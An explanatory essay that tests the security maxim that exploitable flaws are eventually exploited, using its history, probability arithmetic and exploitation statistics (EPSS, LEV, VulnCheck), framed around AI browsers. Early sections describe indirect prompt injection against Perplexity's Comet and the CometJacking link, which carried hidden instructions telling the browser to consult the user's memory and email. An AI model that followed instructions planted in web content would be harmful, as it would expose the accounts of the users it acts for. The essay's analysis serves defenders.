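# The maxim that exploitable vulnerabilities are eventually exploited, and what it means for AI browsers

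## What the maxim says and where it comes from

A common maxim in computer security is that attackers eventually exploit every exploitable vulnerability. Engineers use it to justify fixing flaws that no criminal has exploited, and critics object that attackers don't exploit most flaws. The disagreement matters for AI browsers, which read web pages and act on them using the user's accounts. Researchers have shown several ways to hijack these browsers, so anyone who builds or uses one has to decide how seriously to take attacks that only researchers have carried out.

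### Basic terms

A vulnerability is a weakness in a system's design, code or configuration that an attacker could use to break its security. For example, the programmer of an address-book program that imports contact cards from emails might reserve space for a 64-character name but forget to make the program check that incoming names fit. A longer name would overwrite neighbouring memory, which holds the address of the instruction the program will run after copying the name. Whoever writes the card can replace that address to choose what the program does next. Fred Schneider (2007), a computer scientist at Cornell University, uses this kind of mistake, called a buffer overflow, to show how attackers can exploit a developer's unexamined assumption, which in this example is that names are short.

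The missing check is the vulnerability. An exploit is a working method of using the vulnerability, in this case a card. Building an exploit may take rare skill, but Schneider notes that its maker can package it so that almost anyone can launch it. A threat is a person or group with the motive and ability to attack, such as a thief who wants the text messages a bank sends to the same phone. Risk combines the chance that an attack succeeds with the harm it would do.

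The attack surface is all the points at which an attacker can feed input to a system or draw data from it. For the address book, these include the card importer, the connection to the backup server and the search box. An attack surface can also include less obvious inputs. Schneider (2011), in *Blueprint for a Science of Cybersecurity*, gives the example of researchers who captured encryption keys by chilling a computer's memory board, which made the temperature of the room an input. In a threat model, the designers state what they are protecting, from whom, which routes an attacker could take, and what they do about each route.

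An AI browser is a web browser or browser extension whose language model reads pages and can click, type and navigate for the user. Examples include Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas. In Atlas's "agent mode", as the programmer Simon Willison described it, ChatGPT takes over navigating the page. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that people already trust browsers with their bank accounts and healthcare portals, and an agent inside the browser may be able to reach whatever the user has open.

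Prompt injection is text that an attacker places in content a language model reads, so that the model follows it as an instruction. It is indirect when it arrives through a page, email or file rather than from the user. Willison (2025), in *Agentic Browser Security*, relayed a finding by the security team at Brave, a rival browser maker: when a user asked Comet to summarize a page, Comet gave part of the page to its model without distinguishing the page's text from the user's request. This enlarges the attack surface because, as Lukasz Olejnik observes in *Security vulnerabilities in AI-powered web browsers*, a site's text and images may now end up as commands, as well as its code.

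One more distinction matters throughout. A demonstrated attack is one that researchers have shown to work, whether or not any criminal has used it. CometJacking is an example. Schneier, in *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers*, quotes a report on it: researchers at the security firm LayerX described a link whose address carried hidden instructions, which told Comet to consult its memory and connected services such as email. Exploitation in the wild is the use of a vulnerability by real attackers against real targets. (Bruce Schneier, a widely read writer on security, is not the Fred Schneider of the buffer overflow.)

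### Early wordings

The maxim has no known author or first printing. A community-edited *List of Security Axioms* includes the saying that anything with code or a computer chip "can be hacked", and gives its origin as unknown. The two oldest variants with a name and date attached are from the 1990s. In 1994, a hacker called Deth Vegetable remarked that a more computerized society is a more hackable one, and in 1997, A.J. Reznor wrote "Everything is hackable". These sayings are all about what attackers *can* do, and the claim that they eventually *will* do it comes from other, older sources.

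One comes from locksmithing, where there was a dispute in the mid-nineteenth century over whether it was responsible to discuss the weaknesses of locks in public. The *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853) argued that it was, because rogues already knew a good deal about picking locks. It said honest people ought to hear of a weakness because the dishonest are "tolerably certain to be the first to apply the knowledge".

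In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), a founding paper of modern cryptography, Shannon assumed that the enemy knows how the cipher works and lacks only the key. His first reason was that this made the problem mathematically tractable. He also called the assumption "pessimistic and hence safe", and realistic in the long run, "since one must expect his system to be found out eventually". Shannon was writing about the secrecy of a design rather than flaws in it, so his assumption is only an ancestor of the maxim. Its realism depends on a forecast about the enemy, but it is safe even if the forecast is wrong, because a cipher that holds up against an enemy who knows the whole design also holds up against one who knows less.

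Generations of students have learned the maxim as the Principle of Easiest Penetration, from Charles Pfleeger's textbook *Security in Computing*. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* dates the first edition to 1989, and lecture slides by Pettersson (2005) credit the wording to Pfleeger in 1997, so the wording dates from 1997 or earlier. The version in InformIT's *Is There a Security Problem in Computing?*, an online chapter of the textbook, reads: "An intruder must be expected to use any available means of penetration." The means need not be the obvious one or the one the defender has guarded against most solidly. For example, a burglar who faces a two-inch metal door and an open window will go through the window.

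This principle only partly supports the maxim. It is about an intruder choosing among ways in, and a burglar who has climbed through the window has no reason to try the door. But the chapter soon adds that strengthening one part of a system may make another part more appealing to intruders, which supports the "eventually" in the maxim. If the owner bars the window, the door becomes the easiest way in. Attackers may ignore a flaw for years only because they have an easier one to exploit.

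The chapter also goes beyond advice and predicts that attackers "can (and will) use any means they can". Its evidence is an anecdote in which researchers reported a vulnerability in a wireless security system to the chief designer, who replied that the attack would work "but no attacker would try it". The textbook tells readers not to believe this for a minute, but it doesn't report whether any attacker tried the attack.

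Hackers in the 1990s had a similar exchange with software companies. *That Vulnerability is “Theoretical”!* (Jericho, 2017) traces the slogan "Making the theoretical practical since 1992", which the hacker group L0pht adopted around 1995. Former members recalled that a Microsoft spokesperson had dismissed a vulnerability as theoretical, and that someone then wrote an exploit to prove otherwise. Jericho could not establish which vulnerability it was. The story shows the risk of dismissing a vulnerability as "theoretical", but it ends with a demonstrated attack rather than exploitation in the wild, and people who quote the maxim often conflate the two.

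### Murphy's computer and Satan's

The maxim sounds like Murphy's law, and writers have long linked the two. *Murphy's Law and Computer Security* (Venema, 1996) reviews some then-recent security problems that Venema thought likely to recur, including programs that in effect advertised their own passwords. But the usual version of the law, that anything that can go wrong will, is about accidents. An eWEEK article gives the 1949 wording, which is about people: if there are several ways to do a job and one of them ends in catastrophe, someone will do it that way. Edward Murphy had seen a technician confused by fittings that could be connected either way round, and his remedy was a plug that fits only one way.

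An attacker can deliberately trigger a flaw that would almost never occur by accident. Suppose a flaw is triggered only by ten particular bytes in a particular order. A random string of ten bytes has roughly a one in 10²⁴ chance of matching, so ordinary use and random testing are unlikely to ever trigger it. Someone who has read the code can enter the right bytes on the first attempt. If a system may be attacked, engineers therefore can't estimate how often a fault will occur from how rare its trigger is.

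*Programming Satan's Computer* (1995), by Ross Anderson and Roger Needham, gave this contrast its lasting name. The paper is about cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages by which machines prove who they are to each other. An ordinary programmer works on Murphy's computer, which fails by chance. A protocol designer works on Satan's computer, and has to assume that an opponent controls the network and can alter messages at will to produce wrong answers "at the most inconvenient possible moment". In his foreword to Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering* (2001), Schneier likewise distinguished reliability, which means surviving random faults, from security, which means surviving an intelligent adversary who tries again and again.

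A bank fraud described in their paper shows how an opponent exploits a flaw. One of Britain's largest banks wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip, so that cash machines could check it while the mainframe was busy overnight. Nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A man with a card-encoding machine changed the account number on his own card to a stranger's, typed his own PIN and withdrew the stranger's money. He then taught the trick to others. The fraud led to at least two criminal trials, and the bank gave up offline checking. A working card with someone else's account number and a known PIN would hardly ever have occurred by chance.

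The paper also shows that serious errors can go unnoticed for years, even in protocols of only a handful of messages. An error in a protocol that Denning and Sacco published in 1982 went unnoticed for twelve years, and one in Needham's own protocol, which he designed with Michael Schroeder in 1978, went unnoticed for seventeen. These cases are good evidence that a design isn't sound just because no one has found a flaw in it for years. They are weaker evidence for the maxim, because the paper credits both discoveries to fellow researchers rather than thieves.

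Some of what Anderson and Needham report counts against the maxim. Surveys of banking systems and utility meters had found that most real security failures came from opportunists exploiting design and management blunders. Many systems in use relied on encryption that a wealthy opponent could have broken, but attackers rarely tried. A designer still has to allow for everything an opponent could do, but anyone forecasting attacks also has to consider what attackers usually do.

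Schneider probably makes the most absolute statement in this tradition. His 2011 essay opens by claiming that a secure system "must defend against all possible attacks", including those the defender does not know about. Taken alone, that standard is impossible to meet, but Schneider denies in the same essay that security requires perfect design and implementation. He hopes for more modest laws, which would state that a given class of defences enforces a given class of policies against a given class of attacks, so that "all possible attacks" means all attacks of a stated kind.

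Schneider took an even more relaxed view in his 2007 draft, where he wrote that defenders don't need to find every vulnerability and should concentrate on those that their own threats could exploit. He added a caution that may be the most defensible form of the maxim, that a vulnerability that is unexploitable today could become exploitable tomorrow because people keep inventing new attacks. The same point appears in a saying that attacks "always get better; they never get worse". PaXTeam (2011), in a comment titled *eventually*, traced the saying to the US National Security Agency by way of Schneier, and was correcting someone who had said this of flaws. People get better at exploiting the flaw in the address book even though the flaw itself doesn't change.

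### Johnston's Infinity Maxim

Roger Johnston led a team at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States that tested security devices by trying to defeat them. His list of sayings, *Physical Security Maxims* (2008), begins with the Infinity Maxim: any security device, system or program has an unlimited number of vulnerabilities, "most of which will never be discovered (by the good guys or bad guys)". If that is right, the maxim that exploitable vulnerabilities are eventually exploited is false in its strict form, because nobody can deliberately exploit a flaw that nobody finds.

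Johnston's reason appears in a later edition that Brownlow Pictures' *physical security maxims* (2010) reposted. His team always found new vulnerabilities when it examined the same device a second or third time, and it found ones that other assessors had missed, and vice versa. A made-up case shows why this suggests a large hidden stock. Two teams examine the same product separately and each finds 20 flaws, but only 2 flaws are on both lists. The later team has rediscovered a tenth of what the earlier one found. If it finds any flaw with about that chance, its 20 finds are a tenth of the total, so there are about 200, of which 162 are still unknown to both. (Easy flaws tend to land on both lists, which enlarges the overlap, so 200 is if anything too low.)

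This kind of experience supports the claim that there are far more vulnerabilities than anyone has found, but not that the number is "unlimited". "Never" is a forecast about how hard people will search, and it looks less safe than it did in 2008. Schneier wrote in 2026 that AI systems are "getting really good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in software", and that the company Aisle had reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller and cheaper models. As searching gets cheaper, fewer flaws stay hidden, although defenders find some of them and can repair those.

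Johnston called his sayings "somewhat cynical and tongue-in-cheek" and estimated that they were "essentially correct 80-90% of the time", though he had no count to support the figure. He had physical security in mind, meaning locks, seals and alarms. In another of the sayings, he says that when security seems to be working, it is usually because no adversary is currently prepared to attack, so a clean record is weak evidence of strength. He also lists common excuses for leaving flaws alone, including the belief that all security devices can be defeated anyway, so people can evidently use the maxim to justify doing nothing.

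### Three readings

The history leaves three different claims under one sentence, and people who argue about the maxim often have different ones in mind.

On the strictest reading, the maxim means that attackers will eventually use every vulnerability. This prediction is hard to test because "eventually" sets no date, and a flaw that has gone unused for ten years could still be used in the eleventh. The only evidence against it would be a flaw that no attacker used before its owners repaired every copy or switched off the last machine, and even then a believer could reply that the flaw was not open for long enough. Schneier, in *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, quotes the abstract of a paper by Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research on a related asymmetry. An observation can show that a system is insecure, but none can show that an arbitrary system is secure, so new information can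 only add to the list of things defenders supposedly must do. Testing the prediction requires choosing a period and counting how many flaws attackers use within it.

A weaker claim is that a system with many flaws will be breached through some of them. This can be true even when the prediction about every flaw is badly wrong. Suppose a system has 200 flaws, each with an independent 2% chance that an attacker ever uses it. On average, attackers would use 4 of the flaws and never use the other 196, but the chance that they use at least one is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%.

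That sum assumes the flaws are exploited independently, which makes a breach look more likely. One group of attackers may decide whether any of the 200 flaws get attention, and in the extreme case, where they use all or none, the chance of a breach falls back to 2%. The sum also treats one exploited flaw as a breach. In *The worst truism in information security* (2018), Gaynor disputes the saying that attackers need only one vulnerability while defenders need to be perfect. No system of any size is free of vulnerabilities, so the saying would make every such system insecure, and Gaynor thinks it is both untrue and harmful to clear reasoning. In a well-built system, an attacker may need to exploit several flaws in a row, and the sum should then count complete chains instead of single flaws.

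The remaining claim is that engineers should design as if attackers will use every flaw. This is advice rather than a forecast. The Principle of Easiest Penetration is mostly advice of this kind, as its phrase "must be expected to" shows. Shannon's assumption is partly so, in that he calls it "pessimistic and hence safe."

Evidence that attackers ignore most flaws refutes the prediction that every flaw will be exploited, but it may not weaken the design rule. In the example of 200 flaws, 98% never hurt anyone. An engineer who therefore fixes none of them still faces a 98% chance of a breach, and nothing in the example identifies the four dangerous flaws in advance. A reliable way to tell beforehand which flaws attackers will ignore would weaken the rule.

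Considering cost can also weaken the maxim. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley argues that if defending against every attack were necessary, doing almost everything would be worth no more than doing nothing, and nobody could rank one precaution above another. He grants that hardly anyone believes this. Pfleeger's textbook includes a Principle of Adequate Protection, under which the effort should match the value of the thing protected. Herley objects that such qualifiers are too vague to help anyone decide which defences to drop, and he tries to settle that by looking at what attacks cost and earn.

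The rule does not require anyone to fix every vulnerability. In 2007, Schneider advised removing each vulnerability that the threats one faces could exploit, or limiting the damage that an attack through it could do. For example, the maker of the address book could assume that someone will eventually get past the card importer, and run the importer as a separate process with no access to the phone's text messages.

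## How often vulnerabilities are exploited

If the daily chance of exploitation holds steady, an unrepaired vulnerability will eventually be exploited, because attackers can try again every day. But if that chance shrinks quickly enough, most vulnerabilities can stay unused forever.

### The arithmetic of "eventually"

A vulnerability's hazard is the chance that attackers first exploit it in a given period, if they have not exploited it before. Take the period to be a month, and call the hazards of successive months h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on. The vulnerability gets through the first month unused with probability 1 − h₁, and through the first two with probability (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂). The chance that attackers have exploited it by the end of month n is therefore:

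F(n) = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ)

The months need not be independent of one another, because each hazard already allows for the earlier months having passed without an attack.

With a constant hazard of 1% a month, F(n) is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 11% after a year, passes 50% after 69 months and reaches 91% after twenty years. F(n) tends to 1 for any constant hazard, however small, so the strictest reading of the maxim is correct in those cases. But "eventually" can mean a very long time. With a hazard of one in a million a month, F(n) takes about 58,000 years to pass 50%.

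Now suppose the hazard starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each month, to 0.9%, then 0.81%, and so on. After five years it is about 0.002% a month, and F has almost levelled off at about 9.5%. More than nine in ten such vulnerabilities would never be exploited.

For hazards below 1, F tends to 1 only if the sum of the hazards grows without limit. In the falling example, the sum never exceeds 0.1. A borderline case is a hazard of 1% divided by the month number, which gives 1%, 0.5%, 0.33% and so on. This sum does grow without limit, so exploitation is eventually certain, but the chance passes 50% only after roughly 10³⁰ months. The universe is less than 2 × 10¹¹ months old. A proof that attackers will eventually exploit a flaw may therefore be no help to an engineer in predicting whether they will do so within a product's lifetime.

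In practice, the hazard falls as owners install patches and retire old machines, and it can jump when someone publishes a working exploit. Once the last vulnerable copy is gone, F can no longer rise. Whether it has come close to 1 by then is an empirical question.

### Many flaws in one system

The same multiplication gives the chance of a breach in a system with many flaws, like the earlier example with 200 flaws. If a system has 50 independent flaws, and each has a 5% chance of being exploited over the system's life, the chance that attackers exploit at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

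That figure changes if the flaws are not independent. Suppose there is a 25% chance that any attacker takes an interest in the product and, if one does, a 20% chance that each flaw is exploited. Each flaw still has a 5% chance overall, and attackers still use 2.5 of the 50 on average. But the chance that they use at least one drops from 92% to just under 25%. If they always used either all the flaws or none, that chance would be 5%.

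Dependence between flaws can also raise the chance of a breach. If attackers always get in and stop after using two or three flaws, a breach is certain even though each flaw may still have only a 5% chance of being exploited. So the 5% figure alone is compatible with any chance of a breach between 5% and 100%. A widely used product that attracts many attackers is probably nearer the top of that range than an obscure one with the same flaws.

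### Forecasting exploitation with EPSS

Every day, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will observe attackers exploiting a given vulnerability in the next 30 days, which is close to a monthly hazard. It scores each entry, called a CVE, in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the standard public list of known flaws. The Cyentia Institute, a research firm, developed the model, and FIRST, an association of security response teams, publishes the scores.

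The model learns from the records of security companies that run large sensor networks. It identifies features of a flaw that tend to precede exploitation in the following month, such as whether an attacker can trigger it remotely and whether it lets them run their own code.

The developers of the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) deliberately don't use past exploitation of a flaw as an input to the model. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025) reproduces their explanation. Sensor records can only mark a flaw as "exploited" or "unknown". When the developers tried including past exploitation, the model treated "unknown" as "not exploited" and gave every such flaw a low score, which made it useless for spotting new targets. Because the model ignores past exploitation, its scores are too low for flaws already under attack. The developers advise people who have evidence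 of exploitation to rely on that evidence instead.

EPSS forecasts exploitation fairly well. According to the Cyentia Institute, a defender who fixes every flaw with a score of 0.1 or more will fix 80% of the flaws that attackers go on to exploit, and about half of the flaws fixed will be ones that attackers target. The scores are therefore useful for deciding what to fix first. But a fifth of the exploited flaws score below 0.1, so EPSS can't reliably identify harmless flaws and doesn't undermine the rule of designing as if attackers will use every flaw.

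EPSS also scores only vulnerabilities with a CVE identifier, so it has no estimate for an AI browser's susceptibility to prompt injection unless someone files that susceptibility as a CVE.

### From monthly scores to a lifetime chance

Peter Mell, then at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and Jonathan Spring, of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), used past EPSS scores to estimate the chance that someone has *already* observed a flaw being exploited. They call this the flaw's Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV) probability.

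The calculation starts on the day a flaw gets its first EPSS score and divides the time since then into 30-day windows. The chance that the flaw gets through every window without observed exploitation is found by multiplying the chances for each window, given no observed exploitation in the earlier ones. For the first window, that chance is 1 minus the flaw's first EPSS score.

The later factors are conditional on a clean record so far. Since EPSS is meant for flaws with no known exploitation, Mell and Spring replace each of these factors with 1 minus the score on the first day of its window. The last window may be shorter than 30 days, so they scale its score down in proportion. Writing EPSSᵢ for the score in window i and wᵢ for the window's length in days, they arrive at:

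LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − EPSS₁ × w₁/30)(1 − EPSS₂ × w₂/30) … (1 − EPSSₜ × wₜ/30)

This is the formula for F(n) with EPSS scores in place of the hazards.

Their main example is CVE-2023-1730, a flaw in a WordPress plugin called SupportCandy that failed to check what users typed. It joined the list in May 2023, and by December 2024 it had been through 20 windows. The first three scores were zero. The next seven climbed from 0.05 to a peak of 0.16, and the last ten fell back to seven of 0.05 and one each of 0.08, 0.04 and 0.06. (The final window was only 21 days long, so its score of 0.08 became 0.06.)

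The three scores of zero contribute factors of 1. The product of the next seven factors, 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.94 × 0.94 × 0.90 × 0.87 × 0.84, is 0.52, so the chance of past exploitation was already 48% by the end of the peak window. Ten more windows with scores of 0.08 or less bring the product down to 0.30, which makes the LEV probability 0.70. No single score exceeded 0.16, so someone who looked only at the current score could have dismissed this flaw every month for a year and a half.

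CVE-2023-29373, a flaw in a Microsoft database driver, is an example of this levelling off. Its scores never exceeded 0.08 and combined to a total of 0.54. The latest score had fallen to 0.00, and if later scores stay there, the total will stay at 0.54. Mell and Spring describe this rise, peak and decline in scores as very typical.

The "≥" sign may not be justified. Mell and Spring treat the scores as lower bounds because past exploitation makes future exploitation more likely, and EPSS ignores it. But that reasoning applies to flaws that attackers have already exploited, while every factor in the product assumes no earlier exploitation. If the scores are too high, the LEV probability will be too, which the paper lists as a possible error. Mell and Spring also say the metric's margin of error is unknown, because testing it would require exploitation records that are not public.

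### A test of the maxim

Adding up the LEV probabilities of a group of flaws gives the number that one would expect attackers to have exploited. Mell and Spring did this for the flaws published since March 2023, when the third and most accurate version of EPSS came out, and then widened the group in steps to include older ones. They expected the exploited share to approach 1, since every extra day is another opportunity for attackers and another score can only push a LEV probability up. Their results, as of 16 January 2025, were:

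| Flaws published | Number | Expected exploited | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Since March 2023 | 66,125 | 1,006 | 1.5% |
| Since February 2022 | 94,440 | 4,410 | 4.7% |
| Since April 2021 | 112,754 | 9,791 | 8.7% |
| At any date | 273,979 | 39,925 | 14.6% |

The share rose with age but stopped far short of 1. Mell and Spring attribute the shortfall to the many old flaws that no longer apply to anything in use, which EPSS apparently scores at almost zero for that reason. In the formula, the hazards fall fast enough for F to level off.

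These figures seem to clearly contradict the strictest reading of the maxim, but their exact values are not very reliable. Subtracting each row from the next gives the share for each age group: 1.5% for the newest flaws, 12% for those published between February 2022 and March 2023, 29% for those published between April 2021 and February 2022, and 19% for everything older. Age alone can hardly explain a jump from 12% to 29% between neighbouring groups. The boundaries between groups are the dates when new versions of EPSS came out, and Mell and Spring warn that the earlier versions were less accurate, so much of the rise may come from differences in scoring.

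The formula understates the share for the oldest group because it counts the years before EPSS began in April 2021 as free of attacks. A flaw from 1999, for example, has no scores for its first 22 years. The 14.6% is therefore closer to an estimate of exploitation since 2021 than of exploitation over each flaw's whole life.

Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* (2024), which draws on the sensor records behind EPSS, also provides a direct check on the total. It counts 13,807 CVEs with any observed exploitation up to May 2024. Mell and Spring's method gives a total of 39,925 for a date less than eight months later. Unseen attacks can't easily explain the gap, because LEV also estimates *observed* exploitation.

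One likely cause is that attackers keep returning to the same flaws. The Cyentia Institute found that most of the flaws exploited in a given month were also exploited the month before. Suppose attackers exploit the same 10 flaws out of 100 every month and never touch the other 90, but EPSS can't distinguish the two groups and scores every flaw 0.10. That score matches the share exploited each month. Over twelve months, the LEV formula turns it into 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%, when the true share is still 10%. Mell and Spring acknowledge that their formula could magnify small errors if its assumption of independence is wrong.

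So the test supports the view that the exploited share levels off, but it relies on forecasts, and some of its errors raise the estimated share while others lower it. Counts of recorded attacks are better evidence.

### Counting recorded exploitation

The 13,807 flaws in the Cyentia study were 5.8% of the 237,687 CVEs published by then. The share had stayed around 6% for years but had dipped recently. The Cyentia Institute attributes the dip to the time attackers take to develop exploits and defenders take to notice them.

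Other figures come from known-exploited lists, which record flaws confirmed to have been used in attacks. A flaw normally stays on such a list permanently. The best-known list is CISA's, which requires a flaw to have a CVE identifier, an available fix or workaround, and relevance to the US government or critical infrastructure. Mell and Spring report that the list had 1,228 entries in December 2024, about 0.5% of all CVEs.

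The security company VulnCheck keeps a broader list. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives VulnCheck's figures for mid-November 2026: 100,222 CVEs published so far that year and 1,363 flaws listed as exploited, or about 1.4%. Another tracker counted 48,150 CVEs in all of 2025, less than half as many. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws.

*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), VulnCheck's half-year report, calculates the 1.4% figure by dividing the number of flaws added to the list in a period by the number of CVEs published in that period. Many of the added flaws are from earlier years, so 1.4% is not the share of 2026's flaws that attackers had exploited. The November figure appears to follow the same method.

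In 2025, VulnCheck added 884 flaws to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities, of which 47.7%, or about 422, had 2025 identifiers (VulnCheck, 2026). That is roughly 1% of the year's 48,150 CVEs, the share given in CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized*. Counting all 884 flaws, regardless of identifier year, raises the figure to 1.8%.

| Source | Counted as exploited | Divided by | Share |
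| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyentia Institute | Any recorded exploitation up to May 2024 | All CVEs to that date | 5.8% |
| Mell and Spring | Entries on CISA's list, December 2024 | All CVEs to that date | 0.5% |
| VulnCheck | 2025 flaws exploited by the end of 2025 | CVEs published in 2025 | 1% |
| VulnCheck | Flaws of any age listed in 2025 | CVEs published in 2025 | 1.8% |
| Cornelißen | Flaws listed in 2026, to mid-November | CVEs published in the same period | 1.4% |

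These percentages can't be read as a trend, so the difference between 6% and 1.4% doesn't show that attackers have lost interest. The Cyentia figure covers decades of flaws and counts any recorded attempt to exploit them, while most flaws in the single-year figures had little time to attract attackers.

The number of published flaws also depends on how hard people look. Suppose attackers exploit 600 of 30,000 published flaws, or 2%. If researchers with AI tools then publish another 30,000 that attackers ignore, the share falls to 1% even though attackers are doing nothing differently. Something like this may explain why Garrity's ratio fell from 2.7% in the second half of 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. Meanwhile, the number of flaws exploited within 31 days of publication barely changed, from 196 in the first half of 2024 to 194 a year later and about 200 in 2026.

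That last comparison is the fairest because it covers the same length of time for every flaw. It doesn't include later exploitation, though, and Garrity cautions that exploitation may yet catch up with publication.

Researchers disagree about how much exploitation has increased. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Cisco's Talos unit found that the number of published vulnerabilities rose 105% in a year, while additions to CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities rose 37%. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Google found an increase of almost 100% in exploitations. VulnCheck's list gained 495 flaws in the first half of 2026. If the November count of 1,363 follows the same rules, the list gained another 868 in the next four and a half months, more than double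 the earlier monthly rate.

So far, attackers do not seem to pay unusual attention to flaws that AI tools find. Garrity checked 1,061 of these flaws against VulnCheck's list and found 14 of them, or 1.3%, on it. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) puts the count at 2 out of 442 for the flaws credited to Anthropic. Most of these flaws are only months old, so both shares could grow.

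An average also hides large differences between flaws. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) finds that real attacks concentrate on a small subset of CVEs. Severity ratings identify some of that subset. According to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation, attackers exploited about 270 of every 10,000 critical-rated flaws within 90 days of publication, compared with 92 of every 10,000 flaws in the next severity band down. Yet 61% of the flaws they exploited were rated below critical, because far more flaws have those lower ratings.

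### What the records miss

All these counts depend on someone noticing an attack and reporting it. Honeypots, which are decoy systems that record what attackers try, do much of this detection. The honeypots behind Zero Day Clock have recorded attacks on only a quarter of the flaws on known-exploited lists, including 45% of the listed flaws in network devices, 2% of those in operating systems, and none in Apple's products. They miss attacks that start with a malicious document on someone's laptop, because those attacks never reach a decoy server.

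Attacks can also be too rare to notice. The Cyentia Institute found that for half of all exploited flaws, attacks were never detected at more than one in 5,000 organizations. An attacker who saves an exploit for a few valuable targets may leave no public record.

Whether a flaw counts as exploited can depend on where people look. In November 2026, VulnCheck published a large batch of flaws in OpenEMR, a free system for managing patients' medical records, and put vulnerable copies of the software on its decoy network. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks over the following weeks, aimed at eight flaws. None of the eight was on CISA's list, so without the decoys they might have counted as unexploited. The case also fits the low shares of flaws that are exploited, since more than 100 OpenEMR flaws became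 public that month and attackers targeted only six of them on the decoys.

The lists also differ for software other than OpenEMR. Garrity reports that VulnCheck's decoys recorded attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws it added to its list in the first half of 2026, and that CISA had listed only 12 of those 61. CISA's narrower scope explains some of the difference. Mell and Spring also found several hundred flaws with LEV probabilities close to 1, many of which were missing from the lists they checked, though this may be partly because LEV tends to overstate.

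Flaws without a CVE identifier are missing from both the exploited and the published counts. Attackers had exploited 23% of VulnCheck's new listings on or before the day the CVE came out, so the statistics left out these flaws until then, and presumably still leave out others. Wider use of identifiers can therefore raise both counts. Zero Day Clock sensibly never divides one by the other, on the grounds that the growing number of organizations allowed to issue CVEs inflated only the published count. But Garrity links the rise in exploited CVEs since 2024 to WordPress security firms that began issuing identifiers for plugins on a large scale.

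EPSS's records can also overstate successful exploitation because they include failed attempts. Mell and Spring note that automated scanners may keep trying to exploit a flaw that every relevant system has already patched. Similarly, an attack on a decoy proves that someone has an exploit and is using it, but not that it has harmed a real victim.

Undercounting is probably the larger error in measuring whether attackers ever use a flaw, since a single missed attack can leave an exploited flaw counted as unexploited. Nobody knows how large the undercount is, but it would have to be enormous for the strictest reading of the maxim to be true. If observers had caught only one exploited flaw in four, correcting the Cyentia figure would raise it to about 23%. For attackers to have used every published flaw by 2024, observers would have to have missed sixteen out of every seventeen.

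## Why attackers leave most vulnerabilities alone

Even allowing for many missed attacks, attackers seem to leave most published flaws alone. Herley gives the fullest explanation, arguing that there are few attackers, that each attempt takes resources, and that most attackers want money. If he is right, engineers can predict some of the flaws that attackers will ignore, and have less reason to design as if attackers will use every flaw.

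### Too few attackers to go round

Herley starts from a traditional threat model in which one defender, Alice, faces one attacker, Mallory, who has a fixed list of attacks. Blocking every attack is enough to keep Alice safe, but it is necessary only if Mallory will try every attack before giving up.

Suppose the list has ten attacks, each of which would work on an undefended Alice. If Mallory tries one at random and moves on, blocking nine cuts her risk by 90%. Partial defence is worthless, and precautions are impossible to rank, only if he tries all ten, because the one she hasn't blocked still gets him in.

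Herley objects that there are too few attackers for most people to face a persistent one, though some targets do. About two billion people used the internet when he wrote. Even with two million criminals, about a third of the number of software developers, there would have been a thousand users for each criminal.

Most people who reuse passwords get away with it in any given year. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) cites a survey in which 90% of people reused passwords across accounts. It also cites estimates that fewer than 5% of users had an account hijacked each year. At a steady 5% a year, though, about 40% of users would have an account hijacked at least once within ten years.

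### Gain and cost

Herley's model covers attackers who want money. They have a reason to continue only if the average gain from an attack exceeds its cost:

E{G} − C > 0

E{G} is the average gain over all attempts, including failures. C is everything the attacker spends, including the cost of finding victims and of turning access into cash. Suppose each attempt costs $2, and one in a hundred succeeds and brings in $150. The average gain is $1.50, so the attacker loses 50 cents per attempt on average, even though the vulnerability is exploitable and every success looks lucrative.

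If attacks cost nothing, this constraint would disappear and Alice could not safely neglect any defence. Herley rejects the common assumption that the cost of online attacks is effectively zero. If attacks were free, he argues, spam would overwhelm all other traffic, and attackers would exhaust every profitable opportunity as soon as it appeared. Infrastructure costs money, and a script that finds dozens of victims today may not find dozens more tomorrow.

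The most important factor is how an attack's cost grows with the number of people attacked. In a scalable attack, doubling the number of targets adds very little to the total cost, or C(2N) ≪ 2 × C(N), where C(N) is the cost of attacking N people. Examples are phishing emails, worms that spread by themselves, and web pages that infect visitors through a browser flaw. Florêncio and Herley mention a spam campaign that reached 350 million people.

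In a non-scalable attack, the effort required grows in proportion to the number of targets. Writing a personalized email takes new work for each victim, as does guessing a password from the name of someone's dog. Herley thinks most types of attack are like this. His earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, argues that an attacker who works on victims one at a time reaches far fewer people and so needs richer ones. That works only if the attacker can see who is rich and wealth is concentrated among a few people.

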